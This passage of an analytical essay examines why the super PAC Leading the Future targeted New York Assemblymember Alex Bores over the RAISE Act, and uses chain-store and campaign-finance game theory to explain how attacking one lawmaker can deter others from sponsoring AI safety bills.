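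"Ideological" is more accurate, though it describes both sides. The bill reflected a belief that companies should not decide alone how much risk of mass harm is acceptable. Leading the Future's donors believe that rapid development with few rules will do more good. By June 2026 Bores himself had described the contest as "one ideology versus another", in a statement to the Associated Press, which Newsday carried. He was replying to opponents who called it a fight between companies.

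### Opposition after the rewrite

In the same report, the Associated Press wrote that Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but had "acceded" to the modified version that became law. The group still continued its campaign against Bores and called his views extreme. On the day of the primary, it told The New Republic that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong".

If Leading the Future could accept the amended RAISE Act, which still differs from SB 53 in several ways, then it could accept some state regulation, and its complaint about a patchwork of state laws was not an objection to every difference between them. In that case, the act itself could no longer explain the group's spending against Bores by 2026.

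The group could still defend its position consistently. Bores accepted the milder law because Hochul had threatened to veto the stronger June version, so the June version is better evidence of what he would do in Congress with fewer constraints. His February plan also supports this reading. It proposed independent tests for powerful models, similar to the yearly audits he had dropped from the state bill, and added a tax on large AI companies. An investor who accepted the amended act might reasonably have spent money to keep those proposals out of Congress.

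Bores published the plan almost three months after the group named him as a target, so it cannot explain the original decision. The group also spent much of its money campaigning on his work at Palantir instead of on federal AI policy. That choice is weak evidence of its motives, because Vlasto told Politico Magazine that the group would run whatever campaign was "most effective" once it entered a race.

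Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* described the decision to target Bores as "payback" for his work on the state bill. Bores himself attributed it to both revenge and self-interest. He wrote in *The Nation* that the industry did not want someone in Washington "who has already beaten them once", and he told NOTUS that the group's $100 million was like a venture capital investment by people who might earn trillions if they kept control of AI. Leading the Future has not accepted either account. Either would explain why the group kept targeting him after the law had changed, as would a sincere fear of his federal plans.

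### The "doomer" charge

Vlasto told Politico Magazine that the December advertisement was meant to present Bores as an "outlier". He said anyone who looked "under the hood" would see that Bores was "part of this 'doomer' ecosystem". "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI could well end in disaster for humanity. Vlasto connected this outlook with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Some of them regard uncontrolled AI as a threat to human survival.

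Bores did have support from these people. In the last quarter of 2025 he received about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew out of effective altruism. Supporters of the movement also attended a fundraiser for Hochul that he co-hosted. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called him "the best politician in a generation". Its writer had given him the legal maximum after reading an essay arguing that donations to his campaign were extremely cost-effective, which is a typical way for an effective altruist to choose a candidate.

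The act also dealt with the movement's main concern, since it covered only very large-scale harm and left ordinary harms, such as scams and biased hiring, to other laws. Vlasto was right that people worried about catastrophe had a particular interest in the bill and its author.

That does not make Bores a "doomer". Donors choose candidates for their own reasons, and his plans for Congress included worker training and the effects of AI on jobs, neither of which has any special connection to human extinction. He also attracted supporters from outside the movement, including Our Revolution, a progressive group founded by Senator Bernie Sanders. The group backed him for his willingness to challenge corporate power, according to *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), a Politico report from May.

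The June bill was an "outlier" in that many people considered it the furthest-reaching AI safety bill in the country. But both houses in Albany passed it by large margins, and it was not an outlier among voters either. NOTUS cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans favoured AI safety even if it slowed development. Favouring safety does not necessarily mean supporting a particular fine or release ban, but the poll makes it hard to present the general idea as a fringe view.

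By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had begun to support mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, Politico reported. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote after the primary that it was not "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. He reasoned that Lasher, unlike Bores, favoured a moratorium on data centres, which Ball thought could harm the industry more.

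### The Anthropic charge

As pro-Bores groups spent more, Vlasto increasingly criticized Anthropic. In May 2026 he said Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", according to Nguyen's *AI tried to bury this politician* in The Verge. He said Anthropic's investors, effective altruists and "dark money fringe tech groups" had bought Bores too, and claimed that they wanted "to buy regulatory control of AI for themselves". In June he told the Associated Press that Leading the Future had predicted "from day one" that Anthropic and its allies would spend millions to send Bores to Congress.

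The charge had a real basis. Political groups with links to Anthropic spent heavily on Bores, and so did Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in the company. By the end of the race, Politico had counted more than $18 million in advertising for Bores and $8 million against him. About $12 million of the advertising for him came from Public First's network. Anthropic also had a possible commercial motive. It already spends a lot on safety, so it could gain from rules that forced competitors such as OpenAI to do the same, although it would have to follow those rules too.

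The charge spread beyond Leading the Future. At a debate, Jack Schlossberg told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", Newsday reported. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, denied that his network was an Anthropic project, saying it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million. The New Republic found the identity of the network's other funders "less clear", so voters had limited ability to check his claim. This partly supports the phrase "dark money", but Leading the Future also has a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors.

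The order of events counts against the Anthropic money as a reason for the original decision:

- **17 November 2025:** Leading the Future names Bores. Carson and Chris Stewart launch Public First at about the same time.
- **December 2025:** Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores appears.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic announces its $20 million gift to Public First Action. Days later, Public First's affiliate for Democratic races begins spending $450,000 to support Bores. By then Leading the Future's side has already spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

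Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. Going by these dates, its own side bought advertisements about Bores first. Larsen said he got involved as a direct result of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. He did not distinguish OpenAI from the super PAC, but his statement suggests that the attack on Bores brought in some of the money that Vlasto later cited to justify it.

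The passages from the November statement that Gizmodo, Common Dreams and Politico Magazine quoted are about the act and do not mention Anthropic. The group could still have targeted Bores because it expected Anthropic's money and wanted to act before it arrived. Vlasto and his colleagues may have discussed the company privately, or named it in remarks that these outlets left out, but the reason they stressed in public was the act.

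Vlasto made a stronger claim about Bores in May, telling Politico that Anthropic's circle had "funded his campaign launch" and had anticipated its later support "long before Leading the Future even existed". Politico's *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* also included a reply from Bores's spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, who said Leading the Future was now claiming that teachers, union workers and LGBTQ+ advocates had been tricked into supporting him. She joked that its AI models "might be having hallucinations again".

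Vlasto's dates are hard to accept. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, before Nadler announced his retirement, so anyone planning to support Bores for this seat would have had to anticipate the vacancy. They might have guessed that the 78-year-old congressman would soon leave, or they might have planned to help Bores run for another office.

The donor figures partly support the claim about his launch. Besides the $420,000 from AI safety donors, Bores raised about $364,000 from employees of major AI companies in the last quarter of 2025, bringing the total from both groups to roughly $784,000. Bores saw the employees' donations as a sign that "a lot of people in the industry want reasonable regulations". But that quarter includes the six weeks after Leading the Future named him, when he was using the threat to raise money. The employee total also combines several companies, and Anthropic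 employees could give their own money without instruction from the company. Bores had substantial early support from people close to AI, but the figures do not show that Anthropic paid for the start of his campaign.

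## Why Bores and not another author or supporter of AI laws

Leading the Future's complaints about the RAISE Act applied to dozens of legislators. BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025) lists 48 sponsors of the Assembly's version, including Micah Lasher and three Republicans, and the New York State Senate's printed text names 13 senators. Public reports show the group campaigning against only one of these 61 legislators, Bores. An article that Rep. Lieu's office posted in July 2026 counted 28 candidates the group had backed nationwide and mentioned only Bores as a candidate it had opposed.

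### Lasher, Gounardes and Wiener

Three other politicians had enough in common with Bores to be worth comparing with him. One was Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote SB 53 and an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047.

| | Role in AI law | Office sought in 2026 | What Leading the Future did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alex Bores** | Drafted the RAISE Act and led it in the Assembly | US House, NY-12, an open seat | Named him its first target in November 2025 and spent about $8 million against him |
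| **Micah Lasher** | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly | US House, NY-12 | No reported campaign against him |
| **Andrew Gounardes** | Led the RAISE Act in the state Senate | State Senate seat up for election, no reported run for Congress | No reported campaign against him |
| **Scott Wiener** | Wrote California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) and SB 53 (signed in 2025) | US House, California's 11th district, an open seat | No reported campaign against him |

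Leading the Future does not appear to have explained publicly why it did not target Lasher or Wiener. When a reporter asked about Bores's loss to Lasher, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

Lasher sponsored the same act and wanted the same seat, but WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that he "didn't attract the same industry targeting". In Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, he called himself the one candidate who had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence". That record was short, since he had joined the Assembly only in January 2025. Adding his name to a bill with 47 other sponsors also took much less effort than writing and negotiating it, as Bores had. An AI investor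 concerned about who would write the next bill had good reason to worry more about Bores.

By that standard, Gounardes mattered about as much as Bores. Bores drafted the bill and then looked for a Senate partner, but Hochul signed the Senate version, which lists Gounardes first. Gounardes was also more hostile to the industry. He had already passed technology laws over its objections, and he said its lobbyists "will lie through their teeth" to prevent regulation, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*. When the group named Bores, it also promised to oppose "policymakers and candidates in states across the country", which would have covered a state senator. But a race for a Brooklyn seat in the state Senate would have attracted far fewer reporters, and winning it would not have given Gounardes a vote on federal preemption.

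It is harder to explain why the group spared Wiener. Politico's *Benioff backtracked. Is San Francisco ready to forget?* (2025) reports that his SB 1047 "infuriated the tech industry" before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In October 2025, Wiener was planning to run for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. Pelosi announced her retirement on 6 November, eleven days before Leading the Future named Bores. Bores and Wiener, who led the country's two most prominent AI safety bills, were therefore both seeking open House seats in heavily Democratic cities, in states where the group had said it would start work.

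Wiener was probably a less attractive target. Newsom had already signed SB 53, so attacking its author could not stop it. The law was a compromise, and by then Wiener had some support in the industry. New India Abroad reported that Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former technology worker who ran against him, even accused him of meeting AI lobbyists and then weakening California's rules until they were "practically meaningless".

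Defeating Wiener would not obviously have helped AI companies either. Mission Local (2026) reported that Chakrabarti and Wiener's other main rival, city supervisor Connie Chan, had both called for regulation. 48 Hills (2026), a San Francisco news site critical of Wiener, pointed out that Chan was to his left on most issues and argued that right-wing donors "would much rather have" Wiener.

California's voting system also made Wiener harder to beat. The top two candidates in its primary advance to the general election regardless of party, so he could have finished second in June and still won in November, while Bores had to finish first in a single primary. Wiener later beat Chan, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported.

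These differences do not mean that Wiener was more moderate than Bores. *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that after his victory he called for testing and auditing requirements and a "kill switch" for AI systems, and opposed broad federal preemption. He also had money from the network that supported Bores. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Public First Action put another $3 million behind him in October 2026. If Anthropic's money had been enough to provoke Leading the Future, Wiener should have faced a similar attack.

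### Possible grounds for the choice

Leading the Future gave only some of the possible reasons for choosing Bores. Journalists and other observers suggested several more, and the rest are inferences from dates and circumstances.

| Possible ground | Where it comes from | Who else it fits |
|---|---|---|
| He led the RAISE Act | Said by the group, which gave his work on the act as its reason | Gounardes, and Wiener for California's law |
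| He was running for the Congress that would decide on preemption | Inferred from the group's aim of a single national law | Lasher and Wiener |
| Hochul had not yet signed his bill | Inferred from the dates | Gounardes and, as a co-sponsor, Lasher |
| The seat was open | Said by observers | Lasher and Wiener |
| In a crowded field, he would probably lose anyway | Said by observers | Lasher, though less so |
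| The district is full of journalists | Said by observers | Lasher |
| His work at Palantir could hurt him with Democrats | Said by the group about its advertising, but only inferred as a reason for choosing him | None of the three |

Of the reasons listed, only his work at Palantir applies to Bores alone. It probably made him easier to attack, but it would have been a strange reason for Leading the Future to pick him, since a Palantir co-founder is among the group's backers.

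The other reasons are stronger together. Of the four, only Bores had led a bill, was still waiting for a governor to sign it and was also running for Congress. He was also well known for his work. He told The Nation that he was one of only three elected officials on *Time* magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The other two were US senators.

Bores's bid for Congress is a less persuasive explanation on its own, because a new House member has little seniority and only one of 435 votes. *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) raised this problem about Wiener, whose experience with AI law did not guarantee him influence as a freshman. Bores might have had more influence than most new members, because colleagues could have relied on his computer science training to draft AI bills. That would have been a reason to prefer Lasher, but probably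 a weak reason to spend $8 million.

### The bill on Hochul's desk

Leading the Future named Bores its first target 32 days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. At the time, she had until the start of the 2026 legislative session to decide on the bill, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025). The group could therefore have hoped to influence her as well as the voters of NY-12.

Its first advertisement supports this idea. It appeared in December, as rumours spread that Hochul might weaken the bill, and it attacked the bill itself. That was early to start persuading voters, who would not choose a candidate for another six months, but a good time to put pressure on a governor who had to decide within weeks. Bores and Gounardes were also about to agree to changes with her, and an attack on one of them might have made both more willing to compromise.

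There is no direct evidence that this was the plan. A simpler explanation for the date is that Bores entered the race in October, so the group could not have opposed his candidacy much before November, and by then it also had the money to do so.

A wish to influence Hochul's decision on the bill also cannot explain most of the campaign against Bores. By mid-February, two months after she signed it, the group had spent about $1.3 million against him, by Politico Magazine's count. It eventually spent $8 million, so more than 80% of the money came after her decision, when the group could influence only the election.

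### NY-12 as a place to fight

NY-12 was a good district for a group that wanted attention. Politico Magazine called it "one of the highest-visibility districts in the United States" because so many journalists and other prominent people live there. Jack Schlossberg's family name also attracted national coverage. Since Nadler was retiring, the group could attack a candidate without antagonizing a sitting member of Congress, who would have been harder to beat and might have retaliated after winning.

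The size of the field made Bores's defeat likely from the start. Someone familiar with AI groups' election spending told Politico Magazine that Leading the Future could "defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory". If eight candidates had equal chances, each would lose seven times out of eight. Bores's chances may have been worse. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC became involved. Leading the Future could reasonably have expected him to lose even if it spent nothing.

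But attacking a candidate in a crowded field is risky, because a little-known candidate's main problem is getting noticed, and the super PAC helped Bores with that. The Associated Press observed in early June that the spending "seemed to elevate his campaign, rather than damage him" (*Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district*, ABC News, 2026).

The district's politics also made it an odd choice. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) cites Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, who noted that the district was very liberal for a group with several major Trump donors to invest in. Bores could raise money and win sympathy by telling Democrats who was attacking him. A target in a Republican primary would not have had that advantage, but the group would have needed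 a Republican who had written a comparable AI law.

The most serious problem was that Lasher, the likely winner if the group stopped Bores, had also sponsored the act. Six days before the primary, Brad Carson of Public First told the Associated Press that his network wanted Bores to win but would not mind a Lasher victory, because it also approved of Lasher's record on AI. "We win either way," he said.

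Carson had a reason to lower expectations. Earlier that month The Nation (2026) had described the two men as effectively tied, and a Bores defeat would embarrass the network that had spent millions on him. The spending also shows that the network did not see the two candidates as interchangeable. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, who said the network wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

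But Carson was largely right on policy. Rogelberg reported that Lasher, after winning, pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores. Leading the Future therefore had little to gain on policy from Lasher beating Bores. The PAC might have preferred one of the other candidates, but there are no reports that it advertised for any of them.

### A prominent author who would probably lose

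Leading the Future most likely wanted a well-known author of an AI bill to lose in public, and cared much less about who took the seat. Bores fitted that purpose better than the other three because Lasher had not led a bill, Gounardes was not in a race that would attract national attention, and Wiener was likely to win.

Adam Billen of Encode AI told Politico Magazine that the group's real goal was "to scare other legislators into submission". His organisation supports AI regulation, so he had an interest in describing its opponents this way. But Kovacevich, who comes from the industry's side, similarly told Rogelberg that such super PACs are partly trying to help friends and hurt opponents, and partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

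The group's timing and spending fit this account. It named Bores as its target in November but did not run its first advertisement until December. If it had only wanted to keep him out of Congress, it could have waited until spring, leaving him less time to raise money and organise a response. Naming him early made sure that people outside Manhattan knew he was under attack and why. The group also spent its money attacking Bores instead of promoting a candidate with friendlier views, which would have been the obvious choice if it cared mainly about the seat.

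The group's other choices suggest that it preferred races it could later count as successes. Of the 28 candidates it had backed by July, 25 had won their primaries, according to the article that Lieu's office posted. Kovacevich pointed out that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who win most of the time anyway. Opposing a candidate who would probably lose would likewise give the group a result it could count as a success.

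The group's reaction to Bores's defeat also casts doubt on this explanation. A group that wanted to make an example of him should have advertised the result, but Politico reported that its spokespeople were "strangely silent" about it. Its election-night statement did not mention him by name. By then, his opponents' money had helped make him a national figure, and he had finished a close second to another critic of the industry. The group may have wanted to make an example of him in November but decided by June that his defeat was a poor one to use.

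The cost is another difficulty, because the group did not need to spend $8 million to claim credit for Bores's defeat if he was going to lose anyway. It probably had not planned to spend that much. But once rival super PACs entered the race and Bores rose in the polls, the group had a strong reason to keep spending, even though Lasher would be little better on policy. A Bores victory would have shown other lawmakers that they could defy the industry and be rewarded for it.

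The choice of Bores also confused the message. Kovacevich described it as a warning to anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input. But Bores had consulted the industry at length, so a legislator who looked closely at his case could have concluded that doing so would not protect them from being targeted.

### Was Bores more extreme, or was the choice a mistake?

Leading the Future's explanation, that Bores held extreme views, is simpler, and the group may well have believed it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the group endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needed to be regulated, so it evidently did not oppose everyone who wanted some regulation. Vlasto said the three believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside", which implies that the group saw Bores as a different kind of politician.

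This could explain why the group disliked Bores, but not why it treated him so differently from the others. Dean Ball thought Lasher was potentially the greater threat to the industry because he supported a moratorium on data centres. Lasher may have adopted that policy after November 2025, in which case it makes the group's later spending harder to explain, but not its original choice. Wiener's record was already public when the group chose Bores. He had written SB 1047, which Newsom considered too broad to sign, before Bores introduced any version of the RAISE Act.

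The group may also have misjudged the district. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (June 2026), Piper argued that it had copied Fairshake's strategy without noticing that voters cared much more about AI than about cryptocurrency. She called Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance". On this view, its leaders expected Manhattan Democrats to pay little attention to who was funding the ads or why.

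National polling supports only part of her argument. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. Rogelberg reported that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th. The group therefore had reason to assume that most voters would decide on other grounds. It may have misjudged NY-12 in particular, where Democrats already distrusted its donors and Bores could make their money an issue in its own right.

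The group could have made this misjudgment and still wanted to make an example of Bores. The misjudgment would explain why it thought an attack in such a liberal district would work, but not why it chose him over Lasher. The group also had a recent precedent in New York. In 2024 Fairshake spent $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, a Democrat whose district covered parts of Westchester and the Bronx, and he lost his primary. But Bowman already faced a strong challenger, and a pro-Israel super PAC spent far more against him than Fairshake did, so his defeat was weak evidence that technology industry money could beat a Democrat in Manhattan.

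## How attacking one lawmaker can warn others

A super PAC can change what many lawmakers do by attacking one of them. Suppose a state legislator sponsors a bill that an industry dislikes. A group funded by the industry announces that it will spend millions to keep that legislator out of Congress, and gives the bill as its reason. Legislators in other states learn from the news what provoked the attack and roughly how much it hurt. Anyone planning a similar bill now has to consider that they could be attacked too, and some will write a weaker bill, let a colleague lead or pick another subject. The group then faces fewer such bills without spending anything against these legislators.

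Attacking one lawmaker to warn others is deterrence, which means stopping people from acting by making them fear the consequences. It depends on what other lawmakers expect, so it can succeed even if the attack fails. A nervous legislator in Ohio might have wanted to avoid months of hostile advertising even if Bores had won. But a well-informed legislator would have had little new to fear if Bores lost for reasons unrelated to the advertising.

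### When a warning works

An attack on one lawmaker can warn others only if they know what prompted it. In November 2025, Leading the Future said it was targeting Alex Bores because of the RAISE Act. Its advertisements did not have to repeat that reason, because political news coverage kept legislators in other states informed. The advertisements could instead use whatever argument might move Manhattan voters, and many were about Palantir.

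The message was less clear about how a legislator could avoid being attacked. The group kept attacking Bores after New York had replaced his bill with a milder one, so nobody could tell which version it would have accepted. That uncertainty might scare legislators away from AI legislation altogether, or it might persuade them that compromise gains them nothing and they may as well write the stronger bill.

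Other lawmakers also have to be able to see the harm, and defeat is the easiest harm to see. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill should care how much difference the attack made, which is harder to judge. Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved, according to one of his allies, and he finished second. That could mean the attack did him little damage or even helped, but legislators who don't look closely might remember only that the industry targeted him and he lost.

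To warn other lawmakers, the group must also be able to repeat the attack. Leading the Future's super PACs reported raising about $81 million, enough for roughly ten campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores. Most state legislative races cost far less than a Manhattan congressional primary, so attacking a state legislator seeking re-election could be much cheaper.

Finally, the legislator must have little to gain from the bill. AI safety is popular in polls, but few voters choose a state legislator because of it, and most sponsors get little publicity for adding their names. Even a small risk could therefore outweigh the benefit. A legislator who believes that AI could kill large numbers of people is harder to deter, because they care more about passing the law than about what it might do for their career.

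### The chain-store paradox

Economists worked out much of this logic while studying shops. In the 1970s the German economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, set out the payoffs in each town like this:

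| What happens | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | *a*, which is more than 1 |
| Rival opens, chain shares the market | *b*, which is between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Rival opens, chain starts a price war | *b* − 1, a loss | −1 |

With only one town, the chain's threat of a price war isn't credible. Once the rival has opened, the chain gets 0 by sharing the market and −1 by fighting, so it shares. The rival can work this out in advance, so it opens.

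Selten showed that the chain would not fight in any of the 20 towns if everyone were perfectly rational and knew everyone else's payoffs. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares the market. The rival in the second-to-last town knows that a fight there could not change what happens in the last one, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival opens. Economists call this result a paradox because it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

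Kreps and Wilson removed the paradox by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share, even in a single town. A chain that dislikes fighting now has a reason to fight, because sharing once would reveal that it is weak, and every later rival would open a store.

Even a small chance that the chain is strong can deter most rivals. In an example from Kreps and Wilson, that chance is one in ten and *b* = ½, so a rival should open only if the probability of a fight is below 50%. With 20 towns, each of the first 16 rivals would face a certain fight and stay out. The 17th would face an 80% chance of a fight and also stay out. The 18th would open because it would face only a 40% chance, since a weak chain has less reason to fight when few towns remain. The chain therefore keeps 17 towns to itself without fighting in any of them.

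*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), published in the same issue of the journal, reached a similar result from a slightly different doubt. Its rivals suspect that the chain may simply follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Attacking an early rival can then be rational even if the attack loses money, provided enough potential rivals are still deciding whether to enter. The chain only has to leave most of the rivals it fights worse off than if they had gone elsewhere, not drive them out of business. The paper also found that as the rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, fights become very rare but the threat can still keep rivals away.

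One of their real examples came from ocean shipping. Government studies in the early 20th century found that established lines had used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers' prices. Milgrom and Roberts admitted it was hard to show that the lines had meant to discourage future competitors. But anyone thinking of entering an industry with that history would at least have considered the possibility.

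### Applying it to AI bills

In the political version, the super PAC is the chain, a legislator is the rival, and sponsoring an AI bill is opening a shop. On this view, the attack on Bores was an early fight that might discourage dozens of other legislators from sponsoring such bills, so it could be worth its cost even though the seat went to a co-sponsor of his act. The doubt that Kreps and Wilson's model requires is also present, because nobody outside the group knows how much its very rich donors would be willing to lose.

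Selten's argument about the last town is weaker in politics because elections have no known final round. Milgrom and Roberts showed that if the line of rivals never ends, a threat to fight each of them can be credible even when the rivals know the chain's motives. But they also found many other possible outcomes in that case, some with less fighting, so an endless series of elections makes deterrence possible but not certain.

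The comparison has other weaknesses. The chain can respond in any town where a rival opens, but Leading the Future had to wait for an election, and it left almost all of the RAISE Act's 61 sponsors alone. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain that shares a single market permanently loses its reputation. Real legislators probably judge less strictly. They might have concluded that the group would punish a bill's main author but ignore people who only added their names. That would still help the industry, because even a bill with many willing co-sponsors needs someone to write and negotiate it.

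### Threats that cost nothing

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) argues that threats explain why American interest groups seem to get so much from politicians for so little money. Government auditors estimated that the federal sugar programme was worth over $1 billion to the sugar industry in 1998. The industry's political committees contributed only $2.8 million in the two-year election cycle ending that year.

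Their answer was that a politician also cares about money that might go to an opponent. Suppose a group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 for supporting its policy and tells that candidate it would otherwise give the opponent $10,000. The candidate has as much reason to agree as if the group had offered $12,000. The weaker candidate also has a reason to support the policy, because doing so keeps the group from giving the stronger one even more. Disclosure records would show only the $2,000.

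A group can also use the same reserve of money to threaten many politicians at once. Eleven sugar industry committees each had at least $10,000, the most a committee could give one candidate over a primary and a general election. Together they could have threatened to give $110,000 to an opponent of each House winner. Across 435 seats, those threats would add up to about $48 million, or 40 times what the industry's committees actually gave to House candidates.

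Super PACs have no such limit. By the same arithmetic, a super PAC with $10 million could threaten every member of the House with a $10 million campaign. But it could pay for only one such campaign, so if two members defied it, it would have to raise more money or leave one of them alone. Chamon and Kaplan predicted that the 2010 court decisions allowing unlimited independent spending would increase interest groups' influence, even though large groups might spend less.

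Chamon and Kaplan's evidence is indirect. They examined House elections from 1984 to 1990 and found that committees that gave to both parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race. Even in the closest races, only about 7% of those committees' money went to both sides in amounts that cancelled out, whereas standard theories predicted that nearly all of it would. This is consistent with groups using threats but doesn't show that any group made one, and Chamon and Kaplan acknowledged that explicit threats are hard to document. They also modelled a single interest group and general elections, while Bores ran in a primary with rival AI groups on either side.

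A more important difference for Bores's case is that the group in their model never has to carry out its threat, because candidates know exactly what it will do and give in. Leading the Future did attack Bores, and for something he had already done. The legislature had passed his bill two months before the super PAC launched, so its threats could not have stopped him from writing it, but they could have influenced what he or others did next. Its attack is closer to an early price war in Kreps and Wilson's model. After seeing the group spend some of its money, politicians have more reason to fear what it hasn't spent.

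### A worked example

In this invented example, 20 legislators in different states are each thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act. Each measures the consequences in percentage points of their chance of winning the next election. For 14 of them, sponsoring the bill is worth 2 points because it would bring some publicity and a few donors. For the other six, it is worth 5 points because they care about AI and want to build a reputation on it.

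An attack by a well-funded group would cut a sponsor's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, say from 80% to 65%. A legislator gives up the bill if the expected loss, which is the chance of an attack times the loss it would cause, is greater than the bill's value. At first, nobody has seen such an attack, and each legislator puts the chance at 2%. The expected loss is 0.3 points, so all 20 legislators go ahead.

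Now suppose a group spends $10 million against one sponsor and promises to do the same to others. The 20 legislators each now put their chance of being next at 20%, which raises their expected loss to 3 points. That is more than the bill is worth to 14 of them, so they drop it, and only the six enthusiasts continue.

| Situation | Chance of attack | Effect of an attack on the odds | Expected effect | Net value to the 14 | Net value to the six | Bills |
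|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 2% | −15 points | −0.3 | +1.7 | +4.7 | 20 |
| After a $10m attack | 20% | −15 points | −3 | −1 | +2 | 6 |
| A rival group defends targets | 20% | −5 points | −1 | +1 | +4 | 20 |
| Attacks cause a backlash | 20% | +5 points | +1 | +3 | +6 | 20 |

At $10 million per attack, the group has paid about $714,000 for each of the 14 bills it prevented. Attacking all 20 sponsors would have cost $200 million. Deterring sponsors also saves the group money later. If all 20 had gone ahead, it would have had to attack four of them, at a cost of $40 million, to match the legislators' estimate of a 20% chance of being attacked. With only six sponsors left, attacking one would be roughly enough.

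The result depends heavily on how likely the legislators think an attack is. The 14 would be deterred only if they put the chance above about 13%. If they thought the group would attack only one sponsor in ten, all of them would carry on, and the $10 million would have affected only the first race. An average also leaves out fear. A legislator who has spent ten years preparing to run for Congress may not want to take a one-in-five risk of a multimillion-dollar attack, even when the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss.

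### Counter-spending and backlash

In the table's third row, another group promises to defend any sponsor who is attacked. Its help reduces the damage from 15 points to 5, and all 14 legislators return to their bills. Public First, which spent millions supporting Bores, had the same aim. Its co-leader Brad Carson told NOTUS that it wanted to persuade candidates that they need not "fear that the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they took up AI policy. He accepted that his side had half as much money, about $50 million against $100 million, but thought public opinion would make up the difference.

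A defender also has to be credible. If Public First had left Bores to face the attack alone, other legislators would have had little reason to expect its help. Kreps and Wilson modelled this in a second version of their game, where the rival also has a reputation to protect. Both sides may keep fighting in the hope that the other gives up first, even when it is almost certain from the start that both will lose money in the short run. This plausibly describes Bores's House primary, where AI groups spent $27 million, including $19 million for Bores, according to Fortune (2026).

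The table's last row shows a backlash, in which the attack makes its target better known and more popular. The chance of being attacked then becomes another reason to sponsor the bill. Bores's allies tried to bring this about on the day of the announcement, when the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, put out a press release congratulating him on becoming the super PAC's first target. Bores later described Leading the Future's spending in *The Nation* as "a credential". Opponents also tried to make the super PAC's money embarrassing to accept. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by the organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, assembled more than 50 groups to ask politicians to reject Leading the Future's support.

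NY-12 was an unusually good place for a backlash against the super PAC because it has many journalists and is hostile to Trump's donors. A little-known legislator facing a $300,000 mail campaign in a state primary might get neither the publicity nor the defenders that Bores got. That legislator could reasonably stay afraid even after seeing Bores do well, because Bores showed only that a famous target could survive.

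Help from a rival group can also hurt a legislator, because voters may dislike AI money on both sides. Lasher appealed to that feeling on election night when he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", Fortune reported. Legislators who accept a rival group's money have to answer the charge that they belong to another part of the same industry, as Bores did. Some legislators would rather avoid the subject of AI than have either side spend millions on them.

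### The cryptocurrency precedent

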